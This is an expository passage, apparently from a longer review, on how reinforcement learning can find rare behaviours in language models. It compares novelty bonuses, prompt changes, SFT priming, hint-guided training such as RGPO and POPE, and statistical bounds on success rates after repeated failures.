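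XPO's bonus also makes its training objective hard to optimise. Foster and colleagues prove a related limit for any algorithm that draws every response it checks from a tilted policy of the form above. Under a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve quickly, such an algorithm cannot both use few checks and run in polynomial time on every task. The result applies to any method that explores only by changing the loss function used to train such a policy. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features, so finding a useful θ requires nearly solving the puzzle.

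Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this problem by choosing among samples from the base model:

1. It draws many pairs of responses and compares their features. It checks a pair only if the difference points in a direction that earlier checks have not covered. The number of checks depends on d, and stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
2. It fits θ to all the rewards collected so far.
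3. It draws about C more responses and keeps one, favouring those with a high predicted reward. It ignores predictions in directions that the first step did not cover, because these could be badly wrong.
4. It checks the response it kept, adds the reward to its data and goes back to the second step.

The number of reward queries does not depend on C, but the guaranteed upper bound on model samples is C multiplied by the square of the number of reward queries and some other factors, so the total could be far more than C. The finished policy can also take about C base-model samples to produce each response, or about a million for a one-in-a-million behaviour, unless somebody trains another model to imitate its responses.

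SpannerSampling is therefore most attractive when checking a response takes a lot of time or labour, as with a human expert or a slow proof checker. But in much of RLVR, generating a response takes more compute than checking it.

A second version of the algorithm can also save model samples, by exploring one token at a time. The number it needs depends on the largest ratio between the ideal policy and the base model at any single token. When C is 2^20, or about a million, that ratio can be only 2 at each of 20 steps, as in the combination lock. But the ideal policy must have the tilted form at every token, so the features of an unfinished response have to indicate how well it is likely to end, which is close to having a process reward. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, and all their algorithms assume that the features stay fixed during training.

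### Novelty in a model's hidden states

A pretrained model already computes something that could serve as features: its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts each token. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, built a simpler, practical method on this idea, called RepExp. It averages the last layer's hidden states over a response to get a vector h, then compares h with the vectors h₁, h₂ and so on of the responses it has already chosen:

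novelty = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ + …

With λ = 1 and vectors of length 1, a response in an entirely new direction scores 1. If the method has chosen nine responses that point the same way, a tenth in that direction scores 0.1.

The researchers first tested the measure without any training. For most benchmarks they drew 6,400 responses per problem, then compared having RepExp repeatedly pick the most novel one for checking with picking at random. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved the efficiency of checking by over 50% on four of the five benchmarks. The gain was largest on hard problems. In the curves they fitted to two combinations of model and task, problems that took 1,000 checks with random picks took about 210 in one and 66 in the other with RepExp. The gain was larger still for protein design, where the average number of checks fell from 240.3 to 6.7, although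 the designs were checked by a structure-prediction program instead of laboratory tests.

In these results, the method reduces the number of responses that need to be checked. Every correct response was already in the pool, and Tuyls and colleagues state that the method uses no less computation than ordinary sampling. This matches the theoretical results for SpannerSampling, which also reduces the number of reward queries.

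In these tests, the weakest models gained nothing from RepExp or did worse with it, presumably because their hidden states capture the meaning of a response less accurately. RepExp also did not help when the researchers sampled the pool of responses at a high temperature. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel but are no more likely to be right.

Another version uses the novelty score in choosing each token, so it changes what the model writes. On 200 hard MATH problems, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling with small sample budgets but more once the budget passed roughly 512 to 640 samples. It needs at least one extra pass through the model for every token, so it may not save computation even when it needs fewer samples.

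In the training experiments, Tuyls and colleagues added a small multiple of the novelty score to the GRPO reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, and measured each rollout's novelty against the others in its group of 8. The table shows how many times fewer samples the RepExp model needed to match the pass@256 of two alternatives, plain GRPO and Unlikeliness, which gives extra reward to correct responses to which the policy assigns low probability.

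| Benchmark | Compared with GRPO | Compared with Unlikeliness |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

GRPO fell below the base model at large k, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, while RepExp matched or beat the base model. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long with RepExp. This is good evidence that some of the narrowing comes from how the model explores during training, and that it can be prevented with a modest increase in training time.

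The RepExp result is much weaker evidence about discovery. Tuyls and colleagues turned the bonus off whenever every rollout in a group was wrong, because they found that leaving it on hurt performance. When the behaviour is rare, every rollout fails in nearly all groups, so the bonus is almost always off on the prompts where the search is hardest. Prakash and Buvanesh's incentive for diversity also failed when there were no successes to build on. The RepExp model's responses were less probable under the base model than GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign of new behaviour, but a less probable response may contain a familiar solution in unusual words.

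### Counting final answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives more direct evidence that ordinary training searches badly. It counts how many training questions the model solved at least once during GRPO, and compares this with how many the unchanged base model solved in the same number of samples. GRPO had solved more at first, but the base model later overtook it, even though the GRPO model had been learning throughout.

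The explanation seems to be the side effect that Zhou describes, in which updates on some questions change the answers to others. As the model settled on fixed answers to questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to questions it had not solved, which made its search on those questions worse than it would have been without training.

Song and colleagues also noticed that the model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. Counting texts is hopeless, but counting answers is easy. Their bonus for an answer a to a question x is

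b = 1/√N(x, a)

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer so far. An answer's first appearance earns 1 and its fourth earns 0.5. To stop the model from collecting the bonus by changing only the last line, they excluded the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the bonus acts on the reasoning before it.

With this bonus the model solved more training questions but did not consistently do better on new ones. The researchers suspect that the model revisited wrong answers too often. They then subtracted a constant from the bonus, so that frequent answers received a penalty. A third version penalises answers that several rollouts in the same batch share, regardless of how often those answers appeared before. The table gives test results in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been through SFT, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had not. Pass@1 is from the best checkpoint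 and pass@32 from the last one.

| Model and training questions | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, bonus minus constant | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 | 24.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 21.8 | 24.3 | 36.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 | 39.5 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 59.4 |

The gains are consistent but small. On the MATH questions the constant was 1, so the adjusted bonus was never above zero. New answers earned nothing extra, and the whole effect came from discouraging repeated ones.

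Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 samples. Both exploration methods solved more of these than GRPO did, and their advantage was larger than on the easier sets. This is the best result for deliberate exploration on questions with no known success, though a model that solves a question once in a thousand tries would still fail all 512 samples about 60% of the time. None of the methods, including GRPO, meaningfully improved performance on the test questions. A bonus for new answers may help a model reach the right number by elimination, which teaches it little about solving other problems.

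### How much each failure rules out

Deliberate exploration saves samples to the extent that a failure tells the learner what else to avoid. In the combination lock, each dead end rules out half of the remaining combinations. Song and colleagues give a formula for the general case, in a simplified model where many lines of reasoning lead to a few answers. If a fraction p of all lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, and seeing the wrong answers lets the learner exclude a fraction r of all lines of reasoning, the first success takes on average at most

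(1 − r)/p

tries. For p = 10^-6, excluding 90% of all lines of reasoning reduces a million tries to 100,000, and excluding 99.9% reduces them to 1,000. If a failure rules out nothing else, the cost stays at about 1/p, however few the possible answers are.

Defenders of deliberate exploration answer the objection about useless novelty by arguing that a pretrained model already knows enough for its hidden states to place a thousand rewordings of one mistake close together, so that one failure counts against them all. RepExp's results support this, especially the finding that stronger models benefit more. But to save samples, the model also has to stop writing those rewordings, and RepExp's selection test only avoids checking them. The measured savings, mostly a few-fold, are far smaller than those on the lock, where a systematic learner needs about 50,000 times fewer tries than random play.

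A second objection is that a bonus cannot reward what the model never samples. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that even in a small grid world, a learner with a count-based bonus has no information about actions it has never taken and still needs random actions to find them. A bonus can push a language model away from familiar failures but gives it no direction towards a success, and there are far more new ways to fail than ways to succeed. The bonus is more useful if the model can reach the behaviour in a few steps, each of them new and likely enough to appear in the samples.

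### Changing the prompt to change the behaviour

Changing the prompt is another way to get different samples from a model. In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) did this mainly with robots, whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One simulated robot arm kept picking up a mug when told to "close the microwave". The same policy, with unchanged weights, sometimes closed the door when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts".

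A separate vision-language model finds these instructions. It uses videos of the failed attempts to describe what went wrong and propose five new instructions, and the robot tries each one ten times. After ten rounds, reinforcement learning starts with a mixture of the original instruction and every new one that has produced a success. Each update changes the probability of the robot's actions under both the instruction it received and the original, so the behaviour carries over to the original. Training uses the original instruction more often as the robot's success rate on it rises.

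Jiang and colleagues chose individual tasks to illustrate how the methods differ. In two of them, ordinary training did not succeed at any reported checkpoint. The table shows success rates in per cent before the first update and after 120 training steps.

| Method | First task, start | First task, end | Second task, start | Second task, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
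| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random changes to the weights | 33.3 | 0 | 47.1 | 0 |
| Prompt Driven Exploration | 4.3 | 77.7 | 0 | 81.8 |

In the second task, the method still had no successes at step 30, so the eventual success may have come from later exploration or from other tasks in the same training run. The row for random changes to the weights shows that a small change was enough to make the untrained policy succeed a third to a half of the time. The untrained policy was probably already close to producing the behaviour, even though that particular instruction did not elicit it.

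The full results are more modest. The robot model GR00T started with no successes on 49 tasks. Prompt Driven Exploration ended with some success on 11 of them and ordinary training on 9, while 35 stayed at zero with both. The new method had a higher average success rate on these tasks, about 20% compared with 13%.

The feedback from failed attempts seems to matter. The researchers also asked for five random paraphrases per task without showing any videos. With these, the untrained policy succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, compared with 29.2% with the refined prompts, and it never succeeded on nine of the ten tasks. The failures had all earned a reward of zero, but the videos showed what the robot was doing wrong, which is information that a scalar reward discards.

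For language models, Jiang and colleagues report only faster early learning. The ordinary method finished ahead on LiveCodeBench, and the two finished level on AIME 2026, where the model was tested on the same 30 problems it had trained on. They also state that their method can only bring out abilities the robot policy already has. The method also gets help from a second model that understands the task. An instruction to push on the door contains part of the solution, though less openly than a hint or partial solution does.

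## The case that the behaviour must first be shown

Someone who knows a rare behaviour can supply an example of it instead of waiting for the model to produce one by chance. In the toy model, training on that example was also far faster than the plain policy gradient. If many tasks fail because the model lacks the same step, a few examples of that step may help with all of them. On this view, trainers should show the model any behaviour that is too rare to find by sampling, then use reinforcement learning to make it reliable.

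### A short round of imitation

The usual way to show a behaviour is to run SFT before reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes when nearly all responses to a prompt earn the same reward. They also found that a small number of SFT steps on as few as 1% of the inputs could be enough for reinforcement learning to work afterwards. SFT only has to make good responses common enough for rewards on the same prompt to differ, which doesn't require teaching the whole task. The result may depend on what the model was doing wrong, since a few examples can more easily stop a model from continuing the passage on NarrativeQA than teach it a new skill.

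Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed a model a way of working through problems. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Neither model had been through SFT. After training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers also looked for two other habits, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

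They then used SFT to prime Llama with worked examples that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched Qwen. It did about as well when the examples displayed the habits but reached wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help. The examples therefore helped by showing how to search, and the model could find the answers itself. But the unprimed Llama already solved some puzzles, so this experiment is better evidence that examples can help a model that has stopped improving than that they are necessary for a first success.

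### Kinds of guided exploration

SFT gives all its help before reinforcement learning begins. Guided exploration gives help during training, usually on the prompts where the model keeps failing.

The most direct way to show a model a behaviour is to have it imitate a teacher's responses alongside its own rollouts. LUFFY, for example, mixes in reasoning written by an expert model and controls how strongly that reasoning affects the update. This gives the model complete, successful responses to learn from, but in wording it might never have generated itself.

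A trainer can instead supply the first part of a correct solution and let the model in training write the rest, so that only the prefix is off-policy. A hint in the prompt can reveal less of the solution. It might only name a useful theorem or include a few solved examples of similar problems.

In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given privileged information, such as a reference solution or a comment on the learner's mistake. The learner generates its own rollout without that information. The copy does not have to generate a response. It computes its probabilities for every possible next token at each position in the learner's rollout, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards them.

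*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on Qwen2.5-3B, a model that had not had SFT. The trained models were tested without hints. GRPO, which uses no guidance, averaged 19.7% on four mathematics benchmarks. Two methods that imitate expert solutions averaged 18.6% (LUFFY) and 21.1% (CHORD), two that supply part of a solution averaged 19.5% (QuestA) and 20.6% (BREAD), and one that gives general advice averaged 21.8% (HINT). The paper's own method, RGPO, averaged 26.8%, though developers' comparisons tend to favour their own method. Among the other five guided methods, no kind of guidance was clearly best, and LUFFY and QuestA did slightly worse than GRPO.

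### What a hint is worth

RGPO first lets the model attempt each problem K times without help. If the model failed every attempt in the previous pass through the data, it also gets K_g attempts with part of a reference solution in the prompt, together with one of its failed responses and the score. Let p be the success rate without the hint and s the success rate with it. The probability of at least one success is then

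1 − (1 − p)^K · (1 − s)^(K_g)

If the model makes all K + K_g attempts without guidance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(K + K_g). The two formulas differ only in the factor for the last K_g attempts, so for the same total number of attempts, guidance makes a success more likely exactly when s exceeds p.

The following table compares four unguided and four guided attempts with eight unguided ones.

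| Unguided rate p | Guided rate s | Chance of a success, half guided | Chance of a success, all unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.1 | 34% | 0.0008% |
| 10^-3 | 0.1 | 35% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 37% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 84% | 94% |

In the top row, the model would need about 421,000 unguided attempts to match the eight guided ones, which is the simplest argument for guidance. In the bottom row, the hint lowers performance, perhaps because it pushes the model away from a method that already works.

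The comparison counts only rollouts, so it leaves out the effort of writing hints and the extra text in the prompt. It also covers only the search for a successful response. The model still has to learn to succeed without the hint, and RGPO does this by fine-tuning it on the guided response as though it had written that response to the original prompt. RGPO keeps a guided response only if it earns a higher reward than every unguided response.

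Phan and colleagues also analysed learning time in a toy model with one correct and one incorrect response. If strong hints produce successes at a steady rate, the number of visits to the prompt needed for learning grows only as log(1/p), as with SFT, compared with at least 1/p for GRPO. When there are many possible responses, fine-tuning on guided successes is sure to raise p only if the loss falls by more than a measure of how much those successes differ from the ones the model would write unaided.

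### POPE

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested prefixes on problems that a model could hardly ever solve. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through SFT. The researchers collected 256 mathematics problems for which the model found no correct answer in 128 attempts, each with up to 32,000 tokens. In a second measurement, 0.57% of the model's attempts succeeded, or about one in 175. At that rate, the model would fail a problem 128 times in a row about 48% of the time.

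For each problem, they took a human-written solution, cut it off at several evenly spaced points, and had the base model continue from each. They kept the shortest prefix that led to a success. If none did, they used a randomly chosen prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts. A guided prompt contained the problem, the prefix and an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. The prefix for each problem stayed the same throughout training, and the model never trained on the text of the human solution.

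The table gives success rates (in per cent) without guidance at test time. The hard problems are the training problems, and AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 are separate competitions.

| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, guided | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
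| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, guided | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, guided | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Guidance helped in every comparison, but ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, and guidance added only two more points. This fits the base model's success rate of 0.57%, at which about 4% of groups of 8 rollouts contain a success. Guidance added almost ten points at pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of different problems the model could solve. The experiment supports guidance as a better way to learn rare solutions, but it is weaker evidence that the solutions have to be shown.

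Qu and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the search without showing the model anything. A bonus for randomness and a higher clipping limit each made the output increasingly random without increasing the number of problems solved. Training directly for pass@k did worse as k rose. These methods encourage variety in general. Qu and colleagues did not test a bonus based on how novel a solution is, such as the one from Tuyls and colleagues.

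### Why the skill carries over to unguided prompts

During training the prefix is part of the prompt, so the model learns to continue from it but gets no direct practice in writing it. Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing a solution into two parts, reaching a useful intermediate position and finishing from there. Suppose the model reaches such a position once in 1,000 attempts and finishes correctly from it once in 100, for an overall success rate of one in 100,000. A prefix that puts the model in that position raises the rate to one in 100, which is high enough for GRPO to learn from. If training then raises the finishing rate to 80%, the unguided success rate becomes one in 1,250, even though the model has never earned a reward on the unguided prompt.

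This works only if the model can recognise a similar position when it reaches one on its own. The researchers think backtracking helps, because a reasoning model often restates the problem, checks earlier steps and starts again, so its guided rollouts also pass through positions it could reach without the prefix.

They tested the idea by changing the instruction. One version of the model had to continue from the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. It solved more problems with guidance than the original version, but its pass@32 without guidance was lower. In one problem they examined closely, the original version's unguided solution reused several ideas from the prefix, while the other version's solution used a different approach.

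The same result may have a simpler explanation. When a model restates the prefix in its own words, those words are part of the rollout, so training on a success makes them more likely. A model told not to restate the prefix doesn't get this practice at writing the first half of the solution. Either way, training that produces more successes with hints can teach the model less about solving problems without them.

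### Easy problems and hard ones

Adding easy problems to the training mix lowered final performance on the hard ones. The base model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time. Pass@1 on the hard set finished at 13.6% without them, 8.2% with 256 of them and 2.2% with 1,000. Pass@16 also fell with 256 but did not fall further with 1,000. With easy problems in the mix, performance on the hard set improved faster at first but levelled off early.

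Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on tasks where it already earns rewards, at the expense of the others. Part of the drop could instead have come from the smaller share of hard problems in the training data. But guidance recovered most of the loss with the same easy problems in the mix, so performance on the hard problems could still improve once attempts at them earned rewards.

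They also trained on just one easy problem and one hard problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, it slowed learning on the hard one considerably. The paper gives conflicting accounts of a related easy problem, which in one place speeds up learning slightly and in another makes it much slower than training on the hard problem alone. In the graph-search study, easier examples made the hard task learnable, but they needed exactly the same search routine as the hard task. The easy mathematics problems in *POPE* shared no such routine with the hard ones, though they did improve the AIME score. Adding easy problems may therefore produce a model that is better overall but worse at the hardest tasks.

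### When an SFT start fails

Qu and colleagues got poor results when they used the same human solutions for SFT. After SFT on the full solutions, the model scored 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME, where the base model scored 48.1%. In a milder version, they trained on the prefix followed by a successful continuation written by the base model, and the model scored 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME. The paper is unclear about whether these scores were measured before or after the later reinforcement learning, but it also reports that reinforcement learning from the milder version solved hardly any more hard problems than ordinary training did.

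They offer two explanations, depending on how long SFT lasts. After many passes over the solutions, the model memorises them and its output becomes too uniform for further search. If SFT stops early, the model no longer writes reliably in either its own style or the solutions' style.

Razin and Gandhi's groups found that a little SFT made later reinforcement learning work, so these failures cannot apply to every kind of SFT. Gandhi and colleagues trained a weak model on reasoning that displayed the habits it lacked, whereas Qu and colleagues trained a model that already reasoned well in its own way on terse human solutions, and imitating them disturbed that skill. A mismatch in style can't be the whole explanation, because even the milder version did harm, although the model itself wrote much of the text. Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions may be enough to narrow the model's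 search. Even when SFT goes well, later reinforcement learning can do little more than sharpen what the model already does, as Bansal and colleagues found.

### Taking the hint away

A model can learn to rely on its hints. Phan and colleagues' clearest demonstration of this is a simulation where each hard problem requires four difficult decisions with 16 options each. An untrained policy gets all four right about once in 65,536 attempts, and each run made only about 1,500 unguided attempts at hard problems. To make the test more realistic, the researchers put errors in the reference solutions for three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. The table shows accuracy on new hard problems without any hints.

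| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the full solution in every prompt | 1.0% |
| GRPO with and without partial hints | 0.4% |
| GRPO and SFT on the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping all guided responses | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping only those that earn a higher reward | 99.5% |

With the full solution in the prompt, the policy learned to copy the final answer. Without the solution, accuracy fell to 1%, the same as guessing among the 100 possible answers. SFT taught the policy the errors in the solutions along with the correct steps. RGPO avoided both problems because the policy followed each revealed step only 70% of the time. It therefore sometimes made the right choice where the solution was wrong, and the reward check kept those responses.

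RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. So few were enough because the same eight kinds of decision recur in all the hard problems. This is the best illustration of how a few examples can replace a huge number of blind samples, but it depends on the overlap between these problems, and problems in real mathematics may overlap less.

The same weakness appeared in a real model, though less severely. On a set of visual mathematics problems, a model that had always trained with full solutions scored 95.2% when it saw the solution and 33.6% when it did not. The RGPO model scored 93.8% with the solution and 38.4% without it. RGPO adjusts the length of its hints for each problem. It reveals one more segment of the solution after a pass in which no unguided attempt succeeds, and one fewer after a pass in which any does. With four attempts per pass, hints tend to get shorter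 once p exceeds about 16%.

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, removed the help on a fixed schedule instead. At first, half of the training prompts began with two solved examples of other problems, and this share fell steadily to zero. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model had to write programs in Q, an unusual language for financial databases. Its pretraining data included Q code, but before this training it solved none of the problems without examples in the prompt and only 0.4% with them. Ordinary GRPO raised its score to 5.0%, and GRPO with the temporary examples, drawn from a bank of only 50 programs, raised it to 26.3%. Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid Q. After that training, 89.1% of its programs were valid, compared with 80.9% after training with the examples, but they solved far fewer problems.

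The benefit depended on the task and the algorithm. With an algorithm called RLOO, the temporary examples raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a word-sorting task from 20.3% to 67.3%, but lowered its scores on two of the other four tasks. On one of these, which involved rearranging grids of numbers, the score fell from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### Guidance for agents

Agents make many decisions in each rollout, so a hint about the whole task may not address the decision that went wrong. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Frans, Rush and colleagues from the coding company Cursor and UC Berkeley used self-distillation to correct individual turns. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had SFT for agentic coding. They wanted it to keep solving software problems while also meeting seven criteria for how it reported its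 work, such as including a table.

When a turn fails a criterion, the software inserts a short piece of advice just before that turn in the copy's context. Training then moves the learner's token probabilities towards the copy's for that turn only. The learner also gets an ordinary reward for each criterion, so reinforcement learning can maintain a behaviour once it appears.

With the rewards alone, three of the seven criteria still had a success rate of 0.00 after 200 steps, or about 205,000 rollouts. With guidance added, they reached 0.85, 0.64 and 0.55. The share of coding problems solved was 0.33 in both cases. Guidance without the rewards did less well and left one of the three criteria at 0.01.

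This is strong evidence that a sentence of advice can save a very large number of rollouts. But a modern language model can certainly write a table when asked, so the advice brought out an ability the model already had but did not use in this situation. The result is therefore consistent with the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more likely. Frans and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were mostly matters of style and format, and that somebody had to design the advice for each criterion.

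The method also needs careful tuning. When the correction was too strong, the model's output became more random and longer, and then its coding performance collapsed. In another test, the agent had to report its progress as a poem at every turn. It never learned to do this through ordinary training. It did learn with guidance, but its coding performance fell if the guidance appeared on every turn instead of only on the failed ones.

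### Solutions the model never sees

A reference solution can also help without appearing in the model's prompt or training text. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) showed the solution only to a judge, a second copy of the base model, which compared each rollout with the solution and scored its progress from 1 to 5. Two failed attempts could therefore earn different rewards, as in Clay and colleagues' experiment. The researchers used these scores to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts, then continued with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards.

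On AIME 2026, the final model scored 61.7% when trained with rewards for complete rollouts and 63.4% with rewards for intermediate steps. Models that instead began with GRPO or self-distillation scored 58.8% and 58.4%, respectively. SFT on the same reference solutions again did harm, cutting the base model's score from 51.5% to 5.7% and its pass@16 from 80.3% to 34.2%. Later reinforcement learning raised the score only to 30.3%.

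The judge's accuracy depended on the solution. A 4-billion-parameter judge misjudged mathematics rollouts about 18% of the time with the right solution, 39% with no solution, and 50%, no better than chance, with the solution to a different problem. In programming, where tests can check the result directly, the solution made almost no difference to the judge, and ordinary GRPO produced a better model in a separate experiment. Hidden solutions are therefore most useful where nobody can write a good automatic test for partial progress.

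### Who has to know the behaviour

Most of these methods require someone to know the behaviour in advance. Anyone who wants a refusal or a particular report format can describe it, and hard mathematics problems often come with human solutions. Unsolved problems have no such solutions, so a trainer who wants a model to go beyond what people know cannot write the demonstration.

Weaker hints reduce this requirement. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a small model suggested two techniques for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without solving the problem or checking that the technique applied. Each rollout received at most one suggestion. After training with 8 rollouts per prompt, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks when tested without hints. GRPO needed 32 rollouts per prompt and about five times as many tokens to reach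 48.7%. Randomly chosen suggestions worked better than the top-ranked ones, which suggests that the hints helped by making the rollouts more varied. But the base model already averaged 40.2%, so the result is evidence of more efficient learning on problems within the model's reach, and provides little evidence about behaviour that almost never appears.

Feedback on a failed attempt requires even less from the trainer. In a puzzle where the model had to make 24 from four numbers, Phan and colleagues replaced the reference solution with comments such as how far the result was from 24. The model solved 36.7% of the puzzles with this feedback, compared with 40.0% with reference solutions. These scores are consistent with a test of only 30 puzzles, in which case the difference is one puzzle.

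A checker can also accept a guided response with faulty reasoning. In one example from Phan and colleagues, the model has to find the smallest square number above 1 whose number of factors is also a square. Its accepted response reaches the correct answer, 36, partly through irrelevant remarks about perfect numbers. RGPO would train the model on that reasoning as well as the answer.

Hints are not enough for some problems. Guidance saves samples only if the model can use it, and s may be as close to zero as p when the model lacks the knowledge to follow a partial solution. Qu and colleagues suggest that trainers may then still have to turn the solution into something the model can imitate. They leave open how to do this without the memorisation and loss of variety that harmed their own SFT runs.

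## Telling a rare behaviour from an absent one

A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may be unable to solve it, or may solve it once in 10,000 attempts. More sampling could find a rare solution, but if the model can't produce one at all, it needs a hint or training on other tasks that makes the solution possible. Much of the disagreement over sharpening and expansion is about how to interpret these failures.

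### What a run of failures rules out

The 3/p rule for waiting times also works in reverse. The chance of k failures in a row falls as the success rate p rises, and it reaches 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

If n independent samples contain no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. *REIN* (2026) applies this formula to small training groups, where 16 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 17%. Wu and colleagues apply it to their largest samples, where 8,192 failures lower the bound to about 0.037%.

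| Failures in a row | Upper bound on p | Successes per million rollouts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312,000 |
| 16 | 17% | 171,000 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 46,000 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 370 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

A behaviour that never appeared in 1,024 attempts could still have a rate near 0.003. At that rate, it would have appeared more than 15,000 times in the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

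That comparison assumes the same rate on every training prompt. If the failures all concern one problem, the chance of finding a solution depends on how often training samples that problem. In Yue and colleagues' runs, each prompt got about 230 rollouts. At a rate of 0.0029, that gives a 49% chance of at least one success, so training could find a solution that 1,024 test samples had missed, but would be about as likely to miss it too.

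The failures also put no lower limit on p. A model with a success rate of one in a million fails 1,024 times in a row 99.9% of the time, so this result barely distinguishes it from a model with a success rate of zero.

Estimates of pass@k are especially crude for problems with few samples. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a trainer that calculates pass@256 from the success rate in 8 rollouts. One success gives a rate of 1/8 and an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1, while no successes give an estimate of 0. If a problem's true success rate is 2%, its pass@256 is 99%, yet 85% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no success and so give an estimate of 0.

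A larger sampling budget can detect rarer behaviours, but any finite budget can still miss a behaviour that is rare enough. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) presents a benchmark of problems that the base model fails to solve within a realistic number of samples. These problems are useful for testing whether training expands what a model can solve, but when a trained model solves one, training may only have raised a success rate that was already above zero.

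Some evidence suggests that many unsolved problems have success rates far below the bound. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that after enough samples, further sampling rarely solves anything new. If many of the unsolved problems had rates near 1/k, another k samples would solve about 63% of those problems. A plateau therefore suggests that few problems have rates in that range. It can't show whether any have rates near one in a million, because going from 1,024 to 2,048 samples adds only a 0.1% chance of solving such a problem.

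Some failures come from the test. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models tend to write longer, less disciplined answers than their trained versions, so a tight token limit cuts off more of them. This can create an apparent crossover between two pass@k curves or hide a real one. The 3/k bound applies to the chance of finishing a correct answer within the limit, which may be much lower than the chance without one.

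### What an average over prompts hides

Suppose a model attempts each of m prompts k times and never produces the behaviour. If its success rates on the prompts, p₁ to p_m, are small, the chance of this is about e^(−k(p₁ + … + p_m)), so the upper bound of 3/k applies to the sum of the rates. The average rate is then at most 3/(mk), m times lower than the bound for a single prompt. But one prompt can account for the whole sum. If a model fails 30 problems 1,024 times each, its average success rate is probably below one in 10,000, though its rate on any one of them could still be as high as 0.0029.

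The problem is worse when testers take only one sample per prompt. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no example of the behaviour, its average rate is probably below 0.0003. This result is equally consistent with a behaviour that has a rate of 0.0003 on every prompt and one that appears every time on 3 prompts in 10,000 and never on the others.

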